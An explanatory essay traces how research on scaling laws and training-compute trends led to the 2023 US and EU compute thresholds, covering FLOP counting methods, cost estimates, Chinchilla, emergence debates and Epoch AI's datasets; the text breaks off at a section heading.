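# How research on AI scaling and computing trends led to legal compute thresholds

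## Training compute and the two thresholds of 2023

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law places duties on the developer of an AI model. In the last months of 2023, the United States set a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the European Union set one of 10^25, a tenth as many. Both reflected the observation that models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and the worry that the most capable models could do the most harm.

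The American threshold appeared in the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October. It covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Companies developing such models had to tell the federal government about their training plans, their protections against theft of the model or interference with its training, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. Until the Secretary of Commerce defined other technical conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies did not need the government's permission to train or release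 a model. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House notified Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025).

The European rule is still law. EU negotiators agreed on it in December 2023 as part of the AI Act, the Union's general statute on AI, which entered into force in August 2024. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the Act presumes that the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models and puts it in the class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the provider must evaluate the model, assess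 and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date from which it would enforce them with fines. The Commission's text of *Article 51* as at 27 July 2026 still has the figure of 10^25, after amendments to other parts of the Act.

### A total, not a speed

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Developers train it on text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. During training, a computer feeds the model a stretch of tokens, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. The computer repeats this until the data run out, which for a large model means trillions of tokens.

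All of this is multiplication and addition, mostly on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store decimals. Each such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations required to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, uses this definition and warns against confusing training compute with the speed of the machine, which is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The paper's example is the A100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Running at that speed for a week, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. It would need about a thousand years to reach the European threshold and ten thousand to reach the American one, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

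Even so, the confusion is common. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, an Associated Press story of September 2024, put the US trigger at 10^26 floating-point operations "per second", or 100 septillion calculations each second. It described the EU rule as a speed too. Taken literally, the law would apply to nobody. An H100, the Nvidia chip that succeeded the A100, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second in the number format most common for training, so reaching 10^26 operations per second would take some 100 billion of them. Another version of the text, Tulane University's *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, omits "per second" and correctly treats the number as a total.

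Part of the confusion comes from the abbreviation, since writers use "FLOPs" for a number of operations and "FLOPS" for operations per second. The US order may have added to the confusion because it also set a separate threshold for speed. Anyone who owned or acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second had to report it, whether or not they had trained anything on it. That speed takes roughly 100,000 H100s. Running at 40% of its maximum, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

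### Two ways of counting

Developers estimate the total number of operations rather than counting each one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two ways to make the estimate.

One works from the design of the model. For each token the computer makes a forward pass, the prediction itself, in which every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. That is two operations per parameter. It then makes a backward pass to work out how each parameter contributed to the error, which costs about twice as much, so four more. Hence:

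C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. The formula suits dense transformers, which have the standard design for language models and use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. For those models, P must be the number used per token, or the estimate will be too high. The formula also leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with one another across a long passage, which is usually a small share of the total in a large model.

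Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. The sum is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 63% of the way to the European threshold and about 6% of the way to the American one. A developer who wanted to go further could enlarge the model, add data, or do both:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
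| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 10^25 |
| 111 billion | 15 trillion | 10^25 |
| 88 billion | 19 trillion | 10^25 |
| 1.1 trillion | 15 trillion | 10^26 |
| 280 billion | 60 trillion | 10^26 |

Because training compute depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, a developer who makes both about 3.2 times larger uses ten times as much compute, which is the gap between the two laws' thresholds. A smaller model can also take more compute than a larger one if it is trained on enough data. One anonymous example in the European Commission's annex has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens, and took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but only 3.3 trillion tokens, and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission regards combining size and data into one number as an advantage because it can then set one threshold instead of two.

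The other way of counting starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reach in practice. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, and achieves 40% utilisation. The chips together perform just under 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They would finish training the 70-billion-parameter model above in 18 days and reach 10^25 FLOP in 29. Reaching 10^26 would take 293 days, or 29 days with ten times as many chips.

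The hardware method requires no knowledge of the model, so a cloud company that rents out the chips could make a fair estimate of a customer's training compute from the number of chips and the hours used. Heim and Koessler list this as one of the metric's advantages. A developer can also do either calculation before training begins, since it has to book the chips and plan the data in advance. The EU's notification duty relies on this, because the European Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts.

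### What goes into the count

Both formulas are easy to apply to one long training run but harder to apply to real development, which involves several steps. Developers first pre-train a model in a large run on general data, then post-train it by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or rewarding it for good answers. They may also use one model to write training data for another.

*Recital 111* of the EU's AI Act includes in training compute all activities meant to raise a model's capabilities before deployment, and names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission has since specified that if a provider generates 100 synthetic samples, keeps the best ten and does not publish them, it must count the compute for all 100. The provider need not count safety tests, failed experiments whose results it discards, or the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs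 it uses to train a smaller one. The last exemption seems generous, because the parent's compute contributes to the smaller model's capabilities.

Heim and Koessler would have counted only pre-training compute. They argue that the experiments linking compute to performance measured pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually took only around 1% as much compute. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, excluding a small robotics model. They also thought it impractical to measure compute again each time someone adapted a model. In 2024 the choice made little difference to which models exceeded the threshold, but it matters more as developers use more compute for post-training.

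The American order was less specific. It defined a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, which, if read strictly, includes storing a value, and it gave no method for calculating the total. But it also covered integer operations, while the EU's text mentions only floating-point ones. Heim and Koessler advised neutral wording in case training moves to other kinds of arithmetic.

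Even with an agreed definition, the compute figure is imprecise. The European Commission accepts any estimate that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 may therefore have used as little as 6.3 × 10^24 or as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. An error of 30% is small compared with the factor of ten between the thresholds in the two laws of 2023, but it would matter to a company that had planned its training run to stay just below a threshold.

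### What the thresholds cost in 2024

In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run at the threshold of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, and one at the threshold of 10^26 about $70 million. They assumed that a developer could rent an H100 chip for $1.80 an hour, which they called rather optimistic. Their estimates cover only the chips for the final large run and exclude staff, earlier experiments and post-training.

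The other estimate, in Jack Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024), includes the full calculation. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumed that an H100 chip costs $2 an hour, has a peak speed of 2,000 trillion operations a second and runs at 40% utilisation. That gives 8 × 10^14 operations a second, or 2.88 × 10^18 an hour. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69.4 million, while the European threshold of 10^25 costs $6.94 million. Clark then multiplied both costs by 1.5 to allow for time lost to bugs and broken hardware.

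| Estimate | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler, final run only | $7 million | $70 million |
| Clark, before allowance for failures | $6.94 million | $69.4 million |
| Clark, after allowance for failures | $10.4 million | $104 million |

Clark's allowance for things going wrong accounts for almost all of the gap between the published figures. Without it, the two figures agree to within 1%, but this is partly luck, because two differences cancel out. Heim and Koessler assume cheaper chips, and their totals imply that each chip performs somewhat fewer operations per second, about 7 × 10^14.

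The peak speed is a bigger source of uncertainty. Clark's 2,000 trillion operations a second is the H100's rate for 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that some developers had begun to use for training. With 16-bit numbers the same chip runs at half the speed, which raises Clark's $69.4 million to about $140 million before any allowance for failures. Clark put the cost of 10^26 operations at $119 million on the older A100, which cannot do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, assuming a higher utilisation of 60% and a rent of 80 cents an hour. Under the European Commission's guidelines every operation counts the same whatever its precision, so a company that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can reach the threshold for about half the money.

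These are 2024 prices. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, and at that rate their $70 million run would cost about $35 million by the second half of 2026. A fixed threshold in operations therefore becomes cheaper to reach over time. In early 2024, though, the dollar figures gave some indication of which companies were above or below each threshold. Clark thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run, while many had spent more than $10 million, and guessed that the French developer Mistral was one of them.

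This arithmetic gives no particular reason to set a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26. The order came with no explanation of its 10^26 threshold. In *Recital 111*, the EU's legislators called training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and asked for an "initial threshold", but didn't explain why it should be 10^25. The remaining questions are who chose the two numbers, what evidence they had, and whether they meant the operation count to stand in for a model's capability, its danger, or its developer's wealth.

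## Scaling experiments: what they showed about compute and capability

The evidence that more compute makes models more capable comes mainly from experiments published between 2017 and 2023. Researchers trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and plotted how their errors fell. The errors fell so regularly that a short formula, called a scaling law, could describe them and often predict the error of a model that nobody had trained yet.

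The usual measure of a language model's error is its loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.30, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69. No model can reach zero on real text, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable.

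### From data to compute, 2017 to 2020

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu varied the amount of data used to train leading models for translation, text prediction, image classification and speech recognition. They trained versions of each model on portions of a dataset, roughly doubling the portion each time, and searched for the model size that did best on each portion. The project used about 50 years of processor time.

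In all four fields the error followed a power law:

error ∝ m^β

Here m is the number of training examples and β is a negative exponent. The closer β is to zero, the more slowly the error falls. The measured exponents were about −0.30 for speech, −0.13 for translation and −0.066 for models that predict words, much closer to zero than the −0.5 or −1 that most earlier theory had predicted. With an exponent of −0.066, ten times as much text lowers the loss by 14%, and halving the loss takes nearly 40,000 times as much. Better designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper.

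Image classifiers trained on fewer than about 25 pictures per category did no better than guessing, but with more pictures their error followed the power law. Hestness and colleagues expected the power law to stop holding once error reached an irreducible level, but none of the real applications they tested got that far.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, added compute to the factors studied. The team trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and word positions, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The team also varied the shape of the models and found that it hardly mattered. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. This is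 convenient for a regulator, who would otherwise have to know how each model is built.

They fitted a separate power law for each of three things that can hold a model back:

| What limits the model | Exponent | Fall in loss from ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20% |
| Compute, divided optimally between size and data | 0.050 | 11% |

Converted into FLOP, their law for compute is:

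L = (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.050

L is the loss and C is the training compute. The large constant has no deeper meaning because it depends on how the developer splits text into tokens. The exponent matters because it determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows. At 10^21 operations, the formula gives a loss of 2.35. Ten times as much compute multiplies that by 10^−0.050, or 0.891, which gives 2.10. Each further tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

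The returns from added compute are small but very steady. Kaplan and colleagues saw the trend hold over eight orders of magnitude of compute, with no sign of deviating at the upper end. They also admitted that they had no solid theory of why it held, which made it hard to know when to trust it.

### Why Chinchilla favoured compute over parameter count

Kaplan and colleagues had also worked out how best to divide additional compute between model size and training data. By their exponents, the best use of ten times the compute was to train a model more than five times as large on less than twice the data. Developers followed this advice. Between 2020 and 2022, the largest language models grew from 175 billion parameters to 530 billion, while most were still trained on about 300 billion tokens.

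Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that this was a mistake. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best balance between model size and training data in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time and picked the best at each level of compute. Second, they set nine compute budgets of up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP and varied model size within each. Third, they fitted one formula to all the results. All three methods suggested that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, so that ten times the compute means roughly 3.2 times as much of each.

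Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and normally shrinks over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, designed for about 130 billion tokens, so shorter runs performed worse than they could have. They had also trained mostly very small models.

To test the new advice, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The table compares Chinchilla with other models on MMLU (exam-style questions in 57 subjects) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages). The compute column uses the formula 6 × P × D.

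| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 43.9% | 60.5% |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 60.0% | 79.3% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | not given | 78.2% |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 67.6% | 83.7% |

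A law that applied above 100 billion parameters would have covered the three weaker models and missed the strongest. Developers could also have easily avoided it by training smaller models on more data, which many would want to do anyway because smaller models are cheaper to run. A compute threshold is harder to avoid this way, because training on more data uses more compute.

Ranking these four models by compute doesn't give the correct order either. The Microsoft and Nvidia model would come first, and Gopher and Chinchilla would be about level, though Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. But the amounts of compute used for the four models are all within a factor of three of each other. Compute is a poor guide to capability when the differences are that small, and becomes a better one when the gap is a factor of ten or a hundred.

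The Chinchilla paper contained an error, which researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, found two years later. It affected the single formula fitted to all the results:

L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that no model can get below, the second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from too little data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) had no access to the original data, so for *Chinchilla Scaling* they recovered data on 245 training runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. The published formula fitted these data badly. It implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was ideal, although Chinchilla itself was trained on 20. Its margins of error were also so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

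The original team confirmed the cause. Their fitting program had averaged errors where it should have summed them, and so had stopped too early. Rounding in the printed version made the fit worse still. After leaving out five outliers, Besiroglu and colleagues obtained:

L = 1.82 + 482 / P^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

The corrected formula gives an ideal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. This agrees with the other two methods, so the correction strengthened the case for the advice that people had taken from the original formula.

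The corrected formula can also be used to estimate how much compute overstates a model's performance when the developer departs from the ideal balance of parameters and training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has over 200 tokens per parameter. If the formula holds at that ratio, a better-balanced model could match its loss with about 58% of the compute.

### Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

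A scaling law is most useful to a regulator if it predicts results in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published seven months before the American order, contains the best-known demonstration. The company fitted a curve of the form L = aC^b + c to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a body of the company's own code, and the prediction was very accurate.

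OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a test called HumanEval, a measure closer to practical skill. It based the predictions on smaller models trained with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It reported very accurate predictions for one of the middle groups and nearly as accurate ones for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

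OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's performance suggested that a developer could know roughly how good a model would be before paying to train it, and that a government could ask about the model at that stage. But OpenAI needed its own smaller models to make the forecast, and an outsider who knew only the number of operations used in training could not have made it. OpenAI also withheld that number for GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

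### From loss to capability

Heim and Koessler describe the reasoning behind a compute threshold as follows. More compute gives lower loss, lower loss tends to come with greater capability, and greater capability can bring greater risk. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm.

The step from compute to loss has the strongest support, at least for models that one team trains in one way. It is less certain when researchers extrapolate. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a newer one, and both fit a full set of training runs almost perfectly. But when fitted to a reduced set and used to predict the most distant runs, the Chinchilla formula had about six times the error of the newer one.

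Models with lower loss usually perform better on average across many tasks, as Chinchilla's results suggest, but they don't always do better on a particular task. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest with prizes of up to $100,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse. They tested the 99 entries on models from several companies, with training compute from 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Eleven entries won prizes in the lowest tier, and none met the standard for a higher one.

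One winning task redefined a familiar symbol, for example by setting π equal to 462, and then posed a question that depended on the new value. Larger models tended to rely more on what they had memorised and less on the instruction. In another task, models had to repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake, and larger models corrected the mistake more often.

Several of these trends later reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the eleven tasks, performance fell with size and then rose again in larger models. GPT-4 likewise did well at judging whether a bet had been worth taking, a task on which accuracy had fallen as earlier models grew. But in a test of whether models would resist an instruction slipped into their input, which matters for security, performance first improved with scale and then declined. A forecast based on the smaller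 models would have wrongly predicted further improvement.

More recent models have the same kind of exceptions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) covers models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and finds that larger ones do worse on 3.9% to 11.3% of problems, depending on the test. On those problems, Meta's Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters scored 48–68%, and those with 70 billion or more scored 41–54%. The researchers selected these problems because they showed the reversal, so the size of the gap is less informative than the small share of problems affected.

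### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Regulators are more worried that a dangerous ability might appear without warning. Kaplan and colleagues raised this possibility in 2020, when they wrote that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of apparent cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the results of the smaller models. On a typical chart, performance stays near the level of guessing over several orders of magnitude of compute and then climbs steeply. They listed the compute at which each ability appeared:

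| Ability | Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers, with working | LaMDA (Google) | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Maths word problems, with step-by-step reasoning | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 2.5 × 10^24 |

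The last of these is the highest figure in the list, a quarter of the European threshold. PaLM was the largest model studied, so there are no data for 10^25 FLOP or beyond, and more abilities may emerge there.

The amount of compute at which an ability appears also varies between models. GPT-3 began to succeed at a test of basic arithmetic at 2 × 10^22 operations, but LaMDA did so only at 10^23. On 14 tasks where the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models scored close to chance, a version of PaLM with fewer parameters and less compute scored above chance, perhaps because of better data. Wei and colleagues warned that an ability first seen at one scale might later be possible at a smaller one as training methods improve.

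Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that sudden jumps in capability as models scale mostly come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. That is less than 3% when p is 70%, about 35% when p is 90%, and about 60% when p is 95%. Accuracy on each token can therefore improve steadily while the test score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

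"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested whether sudden jumps in ability between smaller and larger models result from how answers are scored. In arithmetic tests of GPT-3 models, counting the wrong digits instead of marking whole answers right or wrong showed gradual improvement with model size rather than a jump. With more test questions, even the small models scored slightly better than chance. The paper also reviewed the emergent abilities that other researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of them appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

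Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They found that loss on six of the emergent tasks improved even while the scores stayed flat, but they thought scoring was an incomplete explanation and did not help predict where the jump would come. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists also thought the new work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* still describes abrupt gains on particular tasks as hard to predict from smaller models.

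The mirage argument does not rule out sudden gains in dangerous capabilities, because some dangerous tasks really are all-or-nothing. An attack on a computer system, for example, may fail completely if one command in ten is wrong. Success at such a task could rise sharply with compute even if the underlying skill improves smoothly. But the rise would come at a different amount of compute for each task, depending on its length and difficulty, so regulators would have no single point on which to base a law.

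Even when models improve smoothly with scale, their scores on the measures people care about can be hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this difficulty on multiple-choice tests to changes in the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. To score a point, a model must give the right option a higher probability than each of the others. A larger model that raises the right option from 20% to 30% still fails if one wrong option has risen from 15% to 35%. Forecasters therefore also have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options, which ordinary scaling laws do not cover.

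### From capability to risk

The scaling experiments provide the least evidence about risk. Heim and Koessler give two plausible reasons, based on argument rather than measurement, to expect risk to grow with capability. The first is that many skills, such as hacking, can be used for both good and bad ends. The second is that people will use a more capable model more widely and depend on it more, so its failures will do more damage.

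Studies that measured harm against scale found different results for different harms. Hoffmann and colleagues compared 25,000 pieces of text from Chinchilla with 25,000 from Gopher, using an automatic score for toxic language. Chinchilla averaged 0.087 and Gopher 0.081, a difference they considered negligible, even though Chinchilla was clearly the better model. Wei and colleagues cited work in which larger models were more likely to reproduce their training data word for word. Larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat common falsehoods, but Chinchilla did much better than Gopher on the same test of truthfulness.

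Neither Kaplan and colleagues nor Hoffmann and colleagues tested for the dangers that the American order was mainly about, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Their curves therefore cannot show how much compute makes a model dangerous.

### No natural cut-off

If there were a special point on the curve, a legislator could put the threshold there. The corrected Chinchilla formula, with 20 tokens per parameter, gives these losses:

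| Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| 10^23 | 2.03 |
| 10^24 | 1.96 |
| 10^25 (EU threshold) | 1.91 |
| 10^26 (US threshold) | 1.88 |
| 10^27 | 1.86 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining distance between the loss and its floor of 1.82, with no abrupt change at either threshold. Between 10^25 and 10^26, the typical probability that the model gives to the right token rises from 14.8% to 15.3%. The loss falls by less than 2%, compared with 11% under the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, which has no floor. These values are extrapolations, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, advises treating any scaling law as a local description of particular experiments rather than a universal theorem. However, a power law with different constants would also pass smoothly through both thresholds.

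Kaplan and colleagues did identify one point at which they expected their scaling laws to break down. Their laws for compute and data could not both hold forever, because the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below what the available data allowed. They calculated that the two laws would contradict each other at around 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and expected their formula to fail by then. Both legal thresholds lie above that range, and the estimate concerned a possible limit to progress rather than danger.

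Hoffmann and colleagues mentioned the two numbers that later became legal thresholds. They estimated that 10^25 FLOP was about the right compute budget for a model with 280 billion parameters, and that a trillion-parameter model was unlikely to be the best choice for anyone with less than 10^26 FLOP. But they took these round figures from an extrapolated line and used them to argue that existing models were too big for their compute budgets.

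The experiments justify ranking similar models by compute. If two models have the same design, similar data and a similar balance between size and data, the one with ten times the compute should have a lower loss and be better at most tasks. The ranking is less reliable across different families, as McKenzie and colleagues cautioned, and the scaling laws describe pre-training, not the reinforcement learning that developers now add. The curves also don't show how high in the ranking a model must be before the law should apply to it. Legislators had to find that number elsewhere, and one obvious source was the compute of the largest models companies had already trained.

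## Datasets of training compute: where the frontier stood in 2023

Most developers don't publish how much compute they used to train a model, but their research papers often contain enough detail to estimate it. From 2018, a few researchers collected such estimates and plotted them by date. In their 2023 data, OpenAI's GPT-4, the largest known model for most of that year, was estimated at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one.

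### OpenAI's count in 2018

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, published the first widely read dataset of training compute in the blog post *AI and compute* (2018), which covered 15 well-known systems. They measured the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a chip or the capacity of a data centre, because they thought it was the measure most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models were.

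They preferred to count operations from a model's design. If a paper gave too little detail for that, they used the hardware method, usually assuming 33% utilisation. Their worked example is AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Its creators had trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s:

2 × (1.58 × 10^12) × 475,200 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

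Counting operations from the network's design gives almost the same answer. AlexNet processed 1.2 million images 90 times each, using 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Each step counts as two operations, and including the backward pass triples the total, which comes to 4.9 × 10^17 operations. Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three and did not expect such close agreement in every case.

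OpenAI's "AI and Compute" (2018) found that the compute of the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. The largest run on its chart was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system from late 2017, which used some 300,000 times AlexNet's compute, or about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At that pace, the largest run would have passed 10^26 FLOP in mid-2020. The largest model of 2020, GPT-3, actually used about 3 × 10^23.

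In the post, OpenAI recommended early work on safety and malicious use, and more public funding for academic AI research, which was becoming expensive. It did not propose any limit or reporting rule.

### Three eras and three growth rates

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 systems dating from 1952 to 2022, about three times as many as anyone before them. They fitted a separate trend to each of three groups:

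| Group | Systems | Doubling time (range) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0–29.3) | 1.5× |
| Regular-scale systems, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3–9.0) | 4.3× |
| Large-scale systems, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7–17.1) | 2.3× |

Before 2010, training compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Deep learning then sped up this growth. In late 2015 companies began training a few systems, starting with AlphaGo, that used a hundred or more times as much compute as the rest. These systems matter most for a rule about the frontier, but they are also the least securely defined group. Sevilla and colleagues picked them by intuition, justified the choice afterwards with a statistical test, and wrote that they were not confident in the distinction.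 The distinction affects estimates of how fast compute grows at the frontier, and a tenfold increase takes 19 months at 4.3 times a year but 33 months at 2.3 times a year.

The paper also explains why earlier results disagreed so much. Amodei and Hernandez fitted one trend line to a few systems, including the first of the very large ones, so the line was steep. Alex Lyzhov later added seven newer models and found that growth had nearly stalled, with a doubling time of over two years between 2018 and 2020, because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. By early 2022, estimates of the doubling time for recent systems ranged from 3.4 months to more than two years.

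### Epoch AI and its database

All six researchers who wrote the 2022 paper later founded Epoch AI with the software developer Edu Roldán. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* dates the founding to April 2022, although the institute's website now gives 2021, when some of the founders were already building the dataset. Its first large grant was $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy, an American funder with a long-standing interest in risks from advanced AI. The founders wanted to forecast when AI would transform the economy and, according to the report, to "enable better governance" of that change.

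The database grew from 123 systems to more than 800 by the end of 2023 and has since passed 3,000. Its core is a list of "notable" models. A model qualifies if it set a record on a recognised test, came from a paper with over 1,000 citations, was historically important, or had many users. For each one, Epoch's staff try to record the training compute, number of parameters, amount of data, hardware and cost.

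Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, follows the 2018 post's order of preference but puts figures published by the developer first. Independent estimates are often close. For example, Epoch's count for the original 2017 transformer is 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP, and OpenAI's figure converts to 7.7 × 10^18.

For some later models, the developers disclosed too little for any of these methods, so Epoch estimated their compute from test scores. Using models with known compute, its researchers fitted a curve relating compute to the score on each test, then read off the compute that matched the undisclosed model's score. When they tried this on models whose compute they knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to place a model on a chart covering many orders of magnitude, but not always accurate enough to apply a threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company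 Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method put it at 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly above the European threshold. Such estimates also can't serve as evidence that compute predicts test scores, because the method relies on that relationship, and Epoch marks them so that researchers can leave them out.

In 2024, Epoch AI revised the growth rate using three times as many estimates as in its 2022 paper. It dropped the old definition of large-scale models and instead counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by compute when released. By that definition, frontier compute had grown 5.3-fold a year since 2010, but growth slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Epoch recommended summarising recent growth as four- to fivefold a year. As of September 2026, it estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold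 a year since 2020, with an interval of four to six.

These rates depend on a few judgement calls. The growth rate of 4.2 times a year since 2018 excludes AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master, which used most of their compute to play simulated games. Including both lowers the rate to 3.3 times a year.

### How Epoch estimated GPT-4

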